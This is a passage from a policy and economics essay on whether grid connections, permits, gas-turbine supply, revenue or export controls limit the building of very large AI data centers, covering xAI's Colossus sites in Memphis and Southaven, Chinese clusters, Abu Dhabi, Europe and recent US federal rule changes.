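It makes sense for each developer to apply more than once. Suppose that getting power six months sooner would add $10 million to the profit of a 200-megawatt site. A second application that costs $100,000, the minimum study fee in Texas, is then worth making if it has more than a 1% chance of getting that result. But every extra application takes up engineers' time, so everyone waits longer and has more reason to apply elsewhere too.

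Withdrawals cause further delay. Once a study finds that a project needs a new line, engineers assume in later studies that the line will exist. If the first developer drops out, nobody builds the line, and the engineers may have to repeat the studies of later projects. In one extreme case, a repeated study raised the upgrade costs of a 242-megawatt wind farm from $33.5 million to $99 million after the farm had started operating. Grid operators now study projects in groups, which makes a single withdrawal less disruptive, but the backlog has continued to grow.

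### Rules, monopolies and missing transformers

Officials could end part of this wait without new equipment. Works in Progress proposes auctioning places in a fast-track study group, so that developers who expect to gain the most from a connection get it first. An auction wouldn't add capacity, so someone else would wait longer. But the owner of a large training cluster could outbid almost anyone, so the first-come rule is a real government barrier for that owner, even though it mostly determines who waits among electricity users as a whole.

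The rule that the grid must be planned for peak demand causes more delay. In 2024, 42% of ERCOT's capacity went unused half the time. A data center that could switch to its own generators during the few hours when the grid is most strained might connect years before the grid upgrades were ready. By May 2026, Texas regulators had approved two such arrangements, in which data centers share a site with an existing power plant. When ERCOT calls, the data centers must cut their use or switch to backup power, and the plants must return their full output to the grid within 30 minutes.

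Utilities are regulated monopolies, so a developer facing a long wait can't hire a competitor. Utilities have a strong reason to build, because regulators let them charge customers for approved spending plus a guaranteed return. The Information reports that investor-owned utilities plan to spend $1.1 trillion over five years, double their rate over the past decade. But the return is based on how much they spend, so it gives them no reason to finish early.

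Permits and equipment both delay the power plants that the grid needs. In PJM, about 24 GW of projects with signed connection agreements have collapsed since 2020, mainly because of refused permits, late equipment or failed financing. Permitting accounted for 29% of changes to project milestones between January 2023 and January 2026, compared with 23% for supply chains. These shares are about the closest thing to a direct measurement of the two causes, and they put government barriers slightly ahead. However, they count changes rather than months lost, and one late transformer can delay a project by years.

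Gas turbines and the transformers that connect power plants to the grid now take three to four years to arrive, up from about 18 months. Slow grid-connection studies can add to that wait, because a utility that waits for a signed connection agreement before starting upgrades also orders its transformers late. Faster studies would help the first developers to receive them, but if everyone ordered sooner, manufacturers' backlogs would grow.

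The grid also has less spare power than one would expect from the number of new plants. American generating capacity has grown by 172 GW since 2010, but much of the growth came from wind and solar, which grid planners can't count on at peak demand. PJM credits solar with 13% of its rated capacity and coal with 84%. CSIS adjusts for this and finds that the country's dependable capacity has stagnated and may have fallen. In PJM's auction for 2027/2028, suppliers offered about 6.5 GW less than PJM needed for its 20% reserve. The reserve target is an official choice, but lowering it would raise the risk of blackouts for other customers.

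### What a year is worth

A one-gigawatt site running at full power all year uses 8.76 terawatt-hours of electricity. Raising the price of power from $50 to $100 per megawatt-hour therefore costs it an extra $438 million a year, only about 4% of the roughly $10 billion in annual income it needs to pay for itself. Spyker's *Gas-Fired Intelligence, Part 2*, a guest article in an investment firm's newsletter, describes $50 as realistic for an efficient gas plant next to a data center.

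How much a firm should pay to open a year earlier depends on what it has already bought. If the chips are in the building and lack only power, a year of waiting costs about $9.5 billion in lost margin, enough to cover the higher electricity price for more than 20 years.

If the firm can order the chips later, it loses only the profit it would have made while waiting. Pandey and colleagues estimate that an AI cloud company takes in $10–12 billion in revenue a year per gigawatt. At $10.4 billion the site only breaks even, so waiting costs nothing. At $12 billion, a lost year costs $1.6 billion, still enough to pay the doubled price for more than three and a half years. They also call opening a 400-megawatt data center six months early "worth billions", but they are counting revenue. On the assumptions used here, the profit at $12 billion per gigawatt would be about $320 million.

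A firm that pays heavily for speed therefore expects to earn well above its costs, has chips it can't plug in, or is worried about a rival. In each case it has money available, and cheaper financing alone wouldn't get it power sooner. But the payment only shows what the firm expects. If the income never arrives, paying for speed will have added to its losses.

Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?*, put the cost of a power plant for a one-gigawatt data center at about $5 billion. They claim that selling AI output to customers can bring in $100 billion per gigawatt a year. At gross margins above 90%, the plant would pay for itself in 20 days.

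This is far too optimistic for a developer's computing as a whole. Anthropic took in $1.73 for each dollar it spent on computing in the third quarter. If it pays $10–12 billion a year for a gigawatt, it takes in about $17–21 billion a year per gigawatt. Much of the difference arises because most of its computing goes to research and training rather than to serving customers.

Even so, a $5 billion power plant adds only about 13% to the $38 billion cost of the data center. Including the power plants, $1 trillion buys about 23 GW of data centers instead of 26 GW. For a firm with enough money, the slow grid raises the cost of a cluster but doesn't prevent it.

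### Colossus in Memphis and Southaven

SpaceXAI, then called xAI, was the first to show how much time on-site generation could save. In 2024, it built the first Colossus cluster in Memphis in 122 days. When the cluster opened, it could reportedly draw only eight megawatts from the grid, about 6% of what its 100,000 chips needed. The company installed 422 megawatts of gas turbines instead of waiting for the utility to upgrade the connection.

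xAI rented much of this equipment to avoid the manufacturers' backlogs. Solaris Energy Infrastructure supplied 16-megawatt turbines small enough to travel by truck, and VoltaGrid supplied truck-mounted gas engines. Tesla batteries smoothed the sudden swings in power demand that training causes. CSIS notes that the rented generators cost far more to run per unit of power than a large plant on the grid.

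The permit dispute began at this site. The NAACP, a civil rights organization, said xAI was running as many as 35 turbines there without permits. The company later removed 20 and obtained permits for the other 15, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Tried to Shut Down Pollution Lawsuit Against Elon Musk's AI*.

xAI put the power plant for Colossus 2 in a different state from the data center. The data center is in Memphis, a few hundred meters north of the Mississippi border. In July 2025 an xAI affiliate bought a former power station site across the border in Southaven, so the company needed its air permits from Mississippi rather than from the Tennessee county that had handled xAI's first site. By August, less than six months after xAI bought the warehouse, SemiAnalysis counted enough chillers at the data center to cool about 200 megawatts. Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI took 15 months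 to reach the same point.

Mississippi's environmental agency told the company that it could run turbines on trailers for up to 12 months without air permits, because they were "mobile" and "temporary". In March 2026 the state's Permit Board unanimously approved a permanent plant to replace them, with 41 turbines and 1.2 GW of capacity.

The NAACP sued on April 14, alleging that xAI had built and run the temporary plant without required Clean Air Act permits. According to The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive*, the complaint lists at least 27 turbines with a combined 495 megawatts. The NAACP estimated that they could emit about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, nearly seven times the 250-ton threshold for a major source. xAI's spending to get power sooner doesn't include any harm to people nearby. Earthjustice, one of the groups representing the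 NAACP, says the nearest homes are half a mile away and an elementary school is a mile away.

On May 6 the NAACP asked the court to stop the turbines while the case continued, the Mississippi Free Press reported. The Justice Department sided with the company in June. It told the court that the suit threatened the power supply for AI used in military operations, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump DOJ Says xAI Gas Turbines Needed for National Security* (2026).

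The number of temporary turbines eventually reached 69. In late July the company said it would need a year to remove them all (Campbell, 2026, *SpaceXAI says it will take a year to fully remove unpermitted gas*). By the end of August it had shut off the first 11 (SuperTalk Mississippi, 2026, *SpaceXAI shuts off 11 temporary turbines powering Southaven data center*). The permanent turbines were late, so the state let some of the temporary ones run for another five months.

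Judge Debra Brown refused on October 19 to let the federal government end the case. She wrote that Congress wanted people to be able to sue even when governments decline to enforce the act (Mississippi Today, *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI*, 2026). On October 30 she also rejected the company's request for dismissal and ruled that the turbines were not "mobile sources" under Mississippi's air-quality plan. *Mississippi Court Rejects SpaceX’s Bid to Toss Out Southaven Turbines Lawsuit* (Ireland, 2026) reports that she confirmed the NAACP's right to sue.

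The permanent plant has done better. The Permit Board upheld its approval of the 41 turbines after a two-day hearing in November (Ireland, 2026, *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX’s Turbines in Southaven*). As of November 30, the federal government had asked permission to appeal the October 19 ruling (Setty, 2026, *Feds Seek Appeal On Bid To End NAACP's XAI Pollution Suit*). The court has not decided whether the company broke the law, and as of early November it had not ruled on the request to stop the turbines.

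A fine alone would probably not have deterred xAI. The NAACP is seeking up to $124,400 per day of violation, according to Bloomberg Government's *NAACP Launches Clean Air Lawsuit Over xAI 'Colossus' Data Center* (2026). After allowing for cooling and spare generators, 495 megawatts of turbines might support a third of a gigawatt of computing, which would earn $9–11 million a day at the cloud revenue given above. The fine would be just over 1% of that revenue. If the court fined the company separately for each of the 27 turbines, the total would be about $3.4 million a day, or about a third of the revenue. An order to shut down the turbines would be much more costly to xAI than either fine.

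xAI avoided the grid queue by paying for turbines, and the legal challenge came only after they were running. By mid-June, two months after the lawsuit was filed, Colossus 2 had reached 946 megawatts. Other developers will find this harder to copy because the October ruling weakens the argument that a turbine on a trailer is exempt in Mississippi. Holbrook and colleagues add that the federal exemption for portable engines doesn't cover turbines of this size, as a federal rule confirmed in January 2026.

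### Engines, fuel cells and full order books

On-site generation has since become common. Holbrook and colleagues count 75 GW of firm orders for generators to power AI data centers directly, including about 20 GW ordered in the second quarter of 2026. Microsoft has signed for more than 5 GW this year. Google plans to use 900 MW of fuel cells in Wyoming, and OpenAI's campus in Shackelford County, Texas, will run on more than 500 gas engines. In September the analysts expected that campus to start operating very soon, although satellite images from April had shown mostly cleared land.

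Far less of this equipment is running. By the end of 2026, on-site plants will supply about 3 GW of American computing capacity, which might require 5 GW of generators. Some orders were for projects that have already failed, and those projects' owners have begun reselling turbines.

Pandey and colleagues compared the main options at the end of 2025:

| Equipment | Cost per kilowatt | Wait for delivery | Time to install |
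|---|---|---|---|
| Turbines derived from jet engines | $1,700–2,000 | 18–36 months | 2–4 weeks |
| Small industrial turbines | $1,500–1,800 | 12–36 months | Weeks, if truck-mounted |
| Gas piston engines | $1,700–2,000 | 15–24 months | Up to 10 months for larger ones |
| Fuel cells | $3,000–4,000 | Not given | Weeks |
| Large turbines with a steam cycle | Not given | Makers taking orders for 2028–29 | About 2 years |

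Fuel cells cost about twice as much as turbines, but they make electricity without burning the gas and emit few pollutants other than carbon dioxide. That makes air permits easier to get, so firms pay part of the extra price to avoid a government barrier. Batteries complement generators but can't replace them, because they usually run for only two to four hours on a charge.

A site without a grid connection also needs extra generators. The Shackelford campus will have 2.3 GW of engines for 1.4 GW of computing equipment. The extra capacity is mostly for cooling on the hottest days and partly to replace engines that fail. Meta and its partner Williams used five kinds of turbine and engine to supply 200 MW in Ohio, apparently because they took whatever they could get in time.

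Small developers often can't afford any of this. Applying for a grid connection used to cost a few million dollars at most, whereas an on-site power plant costs billions. Lenders want the developer to have a tenant first, the tenant wants a credible opening date, and the developer can't offer one without paying deposits on equipment. Access to private finance therefore determines which developers can avoid the slow public process of getting a grid connection.

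The largest manufacturers have expanded cautiously. GE Vernova plans to make 24 GW of gas turbines a year, which would only return it to its 2007–2016 level. Siemens Energy aims to go from about 20 GW to more than 30 GW by 2028–30. Both went through the last boom, when GE shipped more than 60 GW in 2001 before orders collapsed. Four Western companies make most of the blades for these machines and would suffer most if AI demand disappeared.

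The supply of smaller equipment has been easier to expand. Twenty-two manufacturers now have data center orders of several hundred megawatts, up from 12 a year earlier. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues say that getting around the big turbine makers' limits proved far easier than many had feared.

### Will power stop the largest clusters?

CSIS wrote in 2025 that electricity was the tightest constraint on American computing capacity and that hyperscalers couldn't power all the chips they already owned. On-site generation at data centers was still rare then. As an example of the value of speed, CSIS cites xAI, which got power faster by paying more for rented generators.

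Analysts at Epoch AI and SemiAnalysis take the opposing view. In December 2025, Epoch AI argued that power was "less of a bottleneck than you think". SemiAnalysis's analysts agree that the grid can't keep up. They expect developers to add 21 GW of data centers in 2026 and 84 GW in 2030, while the grid gains only about 15–20 GW of dependable capacity a year, some of it for other customers. But they expect on-site plants to fill the gap and to power well over half of new data centers from 2028.

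That forecast is optimistic, because it implies a market for more than 50 GW of on-site equipment a year by 2029, nearly as much as GE Vernova and Siemens Energy together plan to make for the whole world. The orders are good evidence that firms will pay, but whether factories, pipelines and permit offices can keep up will be clear only once the equipment is delivered.

Customers rent chips that are already running, so a shortage of either chips or powered buildings would raise rents. This year's rise in chip rents therefore doesn't show which is in short supply.

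A trillion-dollar cluster would need far more on-site generation than Colossus did. At the Shackelford campus's ratio of generators to computing equipment, a 26 GW cluster would need about 43 GW of generators, more than half of all firm orders so far. Developers ordered 20 GW in a single quarter, so an order that size isn't absurd for a project due in 2030, but the buyer would have to place it years ahead.

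The cluster would also need about 5–6 billion cubic feet of gas a day at full power. Spyker expects data centers and coal plant closures to add 10–12 billion cubic feet to daily demand over the next decade, and doubts that producers can both meet that demand and supply new export terminals. He expects data centers to outbid the exporters, because they could still afford electricity at gas prices that make American exports too expensive for Asian buyers.

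Developers could also split the cluster across several sites. Epoch AI has sketched a 10 GW training run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometers apart, each needing less than a gigawatt of electricity for computing. It expects developers to build single sites of several gigawatts first, which suggests that for now they would rather pay for generators in one place than link a dozen sites with ordinary grid connections.

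## Comparing countries with different rules and different money

American developers who don't want to wait for the grid can buy their own generators or build in a country where permits and power come faster. The largest training clusters would be in countries that approve them quickly if permission were the main limit, but in the countries where the leading developers and their lenders are if expected profit mattered more.

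This comparison is more useful for identifying what a country needs to get its first large cluster than for identifying what limits the next one. The United States could have the world's largest clusters even if permits were stopping its firms from building more.

### Where the chips are

Customs records and production data give the best picture of where AI chips end up. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses them to estimate that 72% of the AI computing power supplied since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself. The American share of new computing power rose from 60 to 63% a year between 2022 and 2024 to about 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026, according to Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that summarizes Epoch AI's data.

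The chips are mostly in the home country of the companies that buy them. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The chips' location fits the private-incentive explanation, and American local opposition hasn't driven them abroad so far. But chips delivered in early 2026 went into buildings that developers had started at least a year earlier, when few places had moratoriums.

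China's share depends a lot on the unit. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's future in AI, gives figures in both gigawatts and H100 equivalents:

| Measure | China's share of the world total |
|---|---|
| AI chips supplied from 2022 to June 2026, by number | 18% |
| The same chips, by computing power | Just under 10% |
| Current AI computing, in gigawatts | 11.5% |
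| Current AI computing, in H100 equivalents | About 5% |

Chinese chips do less computing per chip and per watt, so counting chips or gigawatts overstates China's computing power. The 5% and 10% figures differ partly because Europe 2031 used a database of chip owners rather than customs records. H100 equivalents can also understate how useful a chip is. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* notes that Nvidia's H20, which China could buy legally until April 2025, counts as only about 0.15 of an H100 but is arguably better than an H100 at serving users.

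Secrecy and smuggling add to the uncertainty. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its figures for Chinese computing power as lower bounds because they cover only verified systems. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000, or roughly a third of the country's total. It made one estimate from evidence of chips being diverted from the legal supply chain and another from evidence of their resale in China, and the two ranges overlap substantially.

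*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes that a system's location doesn't show who uses its chips, because customers can rent many of these systems remotely. ServerNews reports an IFP estimate that Chinese users have access to the equivalent of 4.6 million H100s, about a million of them through foreign cloud services.

The largest distortion in this comparison comes from American export controls. They keep the best chips out of China, so the locations of the largest clusters partly reflect where the US government allows chips to be exported.

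### China has the power but not the chips

China is the clearest case of a country that makes building easy. It added more than eight times as much generating capacity as the United States in 2025, according to Heffernan's market commentary *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two*. Its local governments compete for data centers. In Inner Mongolia, projects in operation account for only 7.46% of planned investment, Trivium China (2026) reports, and the central government has repeatedly warned officials not to overbuild.

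Even so, the Chinese sites Epoch AI has examined are small. The table compares them with the largest American site and a Malaysian one.

| Site | Country | IT power | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | United States | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 |
| DayOne Nusajaya | Malaysia | 473 MW | Not given |
| VNET Bayin Ulanqab | China | 221 MW | 123,000 |
| Huawei Horinger | China | 170 MW | 81,000 |

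These sites were not built unusually fast. At Horinger, workers began clearing land in October 2023. The first building was running 20 months later, and the site took 34 months to reach 170 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* describes a quicker project that reached 221 megawatts in 20 months and may be for ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Colossus 2 reached more than four times that capacity in 16 months.

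In a November 2026 study, Epoch AI estimated that the Horinger site had about 7% of Colossus 2's computing capacity. According to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, Epoch AI used the site's cooling equipment and Huawei's chip sales to estimate that it held about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910Bs. Epoch AI checked this estimate against the site's 304-megawatt substation and 230 megawatts of backup generators. The 7% is consistent with Epoch AI's August figure for Colossus 2 of 1.112 million H100 equivalents. Based on the newer figure of 1.475 million, Horinger has about 5.5% of Colossus 2's capacity.

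The gap is 18-fold because Colossus 2 has 7.3 times as much power and gets 2.5 times as much computing out of each megawatt. Export controls contribute to the gap in efficiency, and they probably explain much of the gap in size, because Huawei can't make enough chips to fill a much larger site.

In *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?* (2026), Epoch AI forecasts that Huawei will produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equivalent in computing capacity to 880,000 H100s, and that Nvidia will produce 5.9 million, equivalent to 23 million H100s. Colossus 2 alone has more computing capacity than all the chips Huawei is expected to make in 2026. Relative to chip supply, however, the Chinese site, Horinger, is larger, with capacity equal to about 9% of Huawei's output for the year, compared with about 6% of Nvidia's for Colossus 2.

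A new project by DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI developer, shows how tight the chip supply is. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei Ascend 950DT chips at a site in Inner Mongolia that could eventually draw around a gigawatt, according to TechNode (2026), citing Bloomberg. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 320,000 of these chips in 2026, so the order would take half of them. The order would provide only about 80,000 H100 equivalents, and its schedule depends on how fast Huawei can produce the chips.

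DeepSeek wants Huawei's 950DT chips for serving users and currently has no plans to train on them. Price may be part of the reason. If a 950DT costs $20,000, as Epoch AI assumes, then per dollar it does less than a third as much arithmetic as Nvidia's B300 but moves about as much data to and from memory. Serving users depends heavily on memory speed, while training needs more arithmetic. Export controls may therefore hold back training clusters more than data centers in general.

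Empty racks fit this account. Epoch AI assumes that only about 76% of Horinger's racks are in use, the reported rate for the surrounding development zone. Racks can also be empty because there are too few customers, but Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, said the company couldn't "even satisfy the demand in China", according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*. He was explaining why Huawei wouldn't sell widely abroad. According to the article, it probably wouldn't have found much demand there, so the remark was also a convenient excuse.

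### Which government is in the way

Huawei's immediate problem is a shortage of high-bandwidth memory. It has relied on stockpiled Samsung memory and smuggling, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out this year. With only Chinese-made memory, Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if it smuggled ten times as much usable memory as China makes in 2028, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's. The controls also keep advanced lithography machines out of China, so the country's leading chip manufacturer, SMIC, can't match TSMC's transistor density this decade.

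Foreign officials could end much of this shortage by changing a rule, so it counts as a government barrier under the test used for American permits. The Council on Foreign Relations estimates that selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give the country more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. An H200 is about as fast at arithmetic as an H100, so three million would be enough for two sites like Colossus 2. The estimate comes from an article that supports the controls, but the arithmetic doesn't depend on that position.

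Beijing is responsible for some of the shortage. Since January, Washington has considered applications to sell H200s to China if exporters show that American buyers won't lose out and submit the chips for testing in the United States. But Chinese regulators have told new data centers that receive state money to use only domestic chips, according to Reuters reporting cited by Heffernan. Those data centers couldn't buy from Nvidia even if Washington dropped its controls.

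### What weaker revenue explains

Chinese developers also earn far less. Epoch AI's *How do Chinese AI companies make money?* (2026) found that China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined AI revenue. Those two companies were taking in $105 billion a year in August, according to Epoch AI (2026), so the six Chinese firms together would earn around $10 billion, about as much as a single one-gigawatt cluster has to earn.

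Several things keep Chinese AI developers' revenue low. Bamboo Works' *Where China’s AI models really make money* describes developers attracting customers with free or very cheap products and selling mostly to businesses through cloud platforms and project contracts. American developers rely more on subscriptions and direct payments for access to their models. Different ways of charging don't fully explain the revenue gap, because Epoch AI's count includes income from consumer apps, business and government contracts and licensing, and indirect income from cloud services and advertising.

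But the shortage of chips also lowers revenue, because companies can't charge users they don't have the chips to serve. The export controls therefore explain part of the 10% figure, but the sources don't show how much.

The gap in computing power can be roughly divided into how much each country spends and how much computing it gets for the money. American hyperscalers will spend about $764 billion this year on AI infrastructure and related investment, 7.5 times the $102 billion that Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance will spend, according to Goldman Sachs figures in Heffernan (2026, *United States vs China*). If a gigawatt costs the same in both countries and Chinese buyers get 2.5 times less computing from it, as at Horinger, the American spending buys nearly 19 times as much computing power.

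Under these assumptions, letting Chinese firms buy Nvidia's chips without changing their budgets would cut the gap from 19-fold to 7.5-fold. The remaining 7.5-fold gap would be due to smaller budgets. This estimate understates the effect of the controls, because the firms would surely spend more if they could buy better chips. It may also overstate the gap in chip quality, since Chinese firms still own many Nvidia chips from legal sales and smuggling.

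Chinese firms' activity abroad suggests they would spend more if chip controls allowed it. NDTV's *How AI Is Rewriting The Global Technology Order* cites a Wall Street Journal report that ByteDance has been using 36,000 advanced Nvidia chips in Malaysia through a cloud partner, a legal way around the controls. ByteDance went where it could get the chips. This is about as close as the country comparison comes to an experiment, because the company and its customers are the same in both places but the chip rules differ.

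IFP forecasts that the computing power available to Chinese users will grow from 4.6 million to 8.8 million H100 equivalents in 2027, with foreign clouds providing 1.8 million of the increase. Export controls therefore move some Chinese demand abroad as well as suppressing some of it. Malaysia has gained as a location for data centers, although it has no leading AI developer of its own. DayOne Nusajaya, near Singapore, was the fifth-largest AI data center in the world in an earlier edition of Epoch AI's list.

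For the next two years, export controls look like a tighter limit than money on a large Chinese cluster. Chinese firms are renting abroad, buying smuggled chips and waiting for Huawei's chips, which they wouldn't do if they had little use for more computing power. For a trillion-dollar cluster, money would become the limit. At this year's rate, the four big Chinese spenders would need almost ten years of their combined budgets to pay for one. The Chinese government could make up the difference, but so far it has warned provinces about waste.

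### Abu Dhabi

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) seems to have China's advantages as well as a legal route to American chips. Its government controls large investment funds, has cheap energy and can approve a site quickly. In May 2025 the UAE and US presidents unveiled a 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi, and work began on the first gigawatt (U.S. Department of Commerce, *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1*, 2025). G42, the UAE's national AI company, leads the project with American partners. At full size, the campus could use electricity equal to a quarter of the country's current demand (Zanon, *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*, 2026).

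Far less has been built than announced, and no operating capacity has been confirmed yet. The first phase is 200 megawatts, or 4% of the campus. El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial* described it as "almost finished" and quoted an executive of a state AI company as saying that work never stopped. In late October 2026, about 17 months after the ceremony, Zanon still described the campus as planned. Colossus 2 reached 946 megawatts in less time, although xAI began with an existing warehouse.

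Fast approval and plentiful money therefore didn't produce a giant cluster quickly, but war makes this case a poor test. Soon after war broke out in the Gulf, Iranian drones struck Amazon data centers in the UAE and Bahrain, and Iran named the Abu Dhabi campus as a target. The UAE is now replacing the single ten-square-mile campus with a network of smaller, fortified sites, according to Reuters reporting cited in *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026). Splitting up the campus makes it less vulnerable but gives up the main advantage of a single site, which is that all the chips can easily work on one model.

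The chips also need American approval. The project began under an agreement between the two governments, so Washington supports it in principle but can still slow or stop deliveries. That control matters more than the local permits. With chips as efficient as those in Colossus 2, the first 200 megawatts would run about 240,000 H100 equivalents, roughly three times as many as Horinger has on slightly less power.

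Saudi Arabia also has three announced sites with a combined 3.5 GW, according to Europe 2031, which considers multi-gigawatt projects outside the United States and Europe less likely to be built. The war has added to that risk. Epoch AI wrote in April that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz probably wouldn't derail AI construction worldwide but could disrupt Gulf investment in it.

### Europe's subsidies and its grid

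Europe has wealthy customers and lenders but only about 5% of the world's AI computing power. Its share has been falling; analysts put it at 6 to 7% in early 2025, according to Europe 2031. By the end of 2026, Europe should have around 2 GW of AI computing capacity, less than twice that of Colossus 2.

Grid limits are a popular explanation for why Europe has so few large AI clusters, but the best-known example, Dublin, can explain only why Ireland gets fewer. Dublin's restrictions on new data centers are expected to last until 2028, and a developer who needs to be there can't avoid them with a better business plan. A developer who only needs to be in Europe has other choices. Most of the continent's AI computing is in the Nordic countries, which have plenty of hydropower, and Europe 2031 expects France to have 37% of Europe's AI computing by 2031. Some old industrial sites in Germany and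 Poland already have gigawatt-scale grid connections.

The European Union has tried to improve the return instead. In 2025 the European Commission proposed raising €20 billion from public and private sources for up to five AI gigafactories, each with about 100,000 advanced chips. If the chips were Nvidia B300s, five gigafactories would together have about 1.25 million H100 equivalents, less than Colossus 2 has now. At $40,000 each, the chips alone would cost $20 billion, so most of the buildings and power equipment would need additional money.

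By June 2025 the Commission had received 76 expressions of interest in the offer, covering 60 sites in 16 countries. These are not binding and, like duplicate applications for a grid connection, are an easy way to keep an option open. They show that firms and local governments would like a share of public money, but they are only weak evidence that private customers want to rent the computing power.

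Signed contracts with customers would be better evidence, as would lenders accepting the risk that the chips sit idle. Anthropic's American data centers had a tenant before the lenders paid out. The developers of a gigafactory without a tenant would have to persuade lenders that demand will appear later, and a construction subsidy does little to reduce the risk that it won't.

Europe 2031 forecasts that under current policy, Europe's capacity will grow to almost 21 GW by 2031, but its share of the world total will rise only briefly, to 8% in 2028, before falling back to just over 5%. Even this forecast is optimistic, because it assumes that most announced projects get built.

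### Whether American firms would leave

American hyperscalers could build in a country with easier rules and bring their own money and customers. Up to mid-2026 they mostly stayed at home, as the rising American share shows. Either American permits were less of a burden than moving, or the alternatives had worse problems, such as a war, a grid with no spare capacity, or uncertainty about getting an export license.

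If the new state pauses become a serious limit, firms should start to move abroad, and the change should be visible from about 2028. Europe 2031 already forecasts that the American share will drop to a little under 70% by 2031, largely because of projects announced elsewhere. If the share dropped much faster while world capacity still grew as expected, that would be good evidence that American rules were pushing clusters abroad. If world capacity also fell short, the cause would be harder to identify, because too few chips or too little revenue could have the same effect.

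## What government measures have changed, and what each diagnosis implies

Countries differ in access to chips, funding and the risk of war as well as in rules, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the rules. A rule change within one country is a better test, because the firms and their customers stay the same. If the old rule was the binding limit, firms should build more once it is removed. The US government has changed its rules on land, environmental review and grid connections since January 2025, but most of the changes are too recent to show up in operating capacity.

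### Federal land

In January 2025, in his last week in office, President Biden ordered the Defense and Energy departments to lease land to companies for gigawatt-scale AI data centers powered by new clean energy. The Institute for Progress objected that the order opened land without a full plan for faster permits and did nothing about the shortage of gas turbines. It also thought requiring clean power put American sites at a disadvantage, because gas was the quickest option.

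President Trump revoked that order in July 2025 and issued his own, which dropped the clean-energy requirement. He told agencies to shorten environmental reviews for data centers above 100 megawatts and offered such projects loans, loan guarantees and tax incentives. The Energy Department then chose four of its sites, in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina, and hoped to have data centers running there by the end of 2027.

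Building on federal land mainly loosens local zoning limits. A gas plant there may still need an air permit from a state agency, because states administer much of the Clean Air Act (Congressional Research Service, 2025). If developers compete for the four federal sites while cheaper private land is available, that will be good evidence that zoning holds them back. If the sites stay empty, the obstacle is more likely to be power or money. So far, the largest operating clusters, Colossus 2 and New Carlisle, are on private land.

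People can also easily mistake announcements of faster federal review for construction. Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Permitting Council Introduces Faster Data Center Permitting Process* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the head of the federal Permitting Council said the council would take on a geothermal data center project in California. That commits officials to a timetable, but the developer still has to drill the wells and find a tenant.

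### Grid connections

In October 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright asked the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) for national rules on connecting large electricity users. FERC did less than he wanted. On June 18, 2026, it ordered six regional grid operators to justify their existing rules or propose better ones. *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules* (Sorg and Paullin, 2026) describes this as putting the operators on a "short leash". Commissioner David LaCerte warned that FERC would dictate the solutions if the operators did too little (quoted in Howland, 2026, *6 takeaways from FERC’s data center interconnection decision*). The order did not cover Texas's main grid, which is largely outside FERC's authority.

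All six grid operators have now filed proposals, which Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026) compares. PJM would study a data center and its power plant together in a single 12-month cycle. It would also connect customers sooner if they agreed to cut their power use within five minutes when the grid is short of power. If a customer failed to do so, PJM would suspend this service for 120 days, and it would end the service after a second failure.

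Operators of most large clusters should accept such terms. A one-gigawatt cluster that had to shut down for 100 hours a year would lose about 1% of its income, or roughly $120 million, while a year's wait with the chips already in the building would cost about $9.5 billion.

The proposals also make connections more expensive. The Southwest Power Pool, which runs the grid in much of the Great Plains, would cap other customers' share of the upgrade costs for a large connection at $25 million. The data center would pay the rest over up to 40 years and provide financial security for it. New England's grid operator would require anyone who wants uninterrupted service to bring new power supply. These terms suit a hyperscaler with cash and will discourage developers from filing speculative requests, which should shorten the queue for everyone else.

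None of this has connected a data center yet. PJM wants several of its changes to take effect on March 16, 2027, but FERC may reject them, as it rejected most of an earlier PJM plan in October. That plan would have required new large users to arrange extra power or be cut off first in an emergency. *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan* (Howland, 2026) reports that FERC found the plan intruded on state authority and appeared discriminatory. PJM kept only a registry of large users. Fox 32 Chicago's *Feds reject parts of plan aimed at protecting Chicago electricity customers* explains that PJM therefore can't cut power to data centers before homes and hospitals unless state officials set rules that data centers lose power first.

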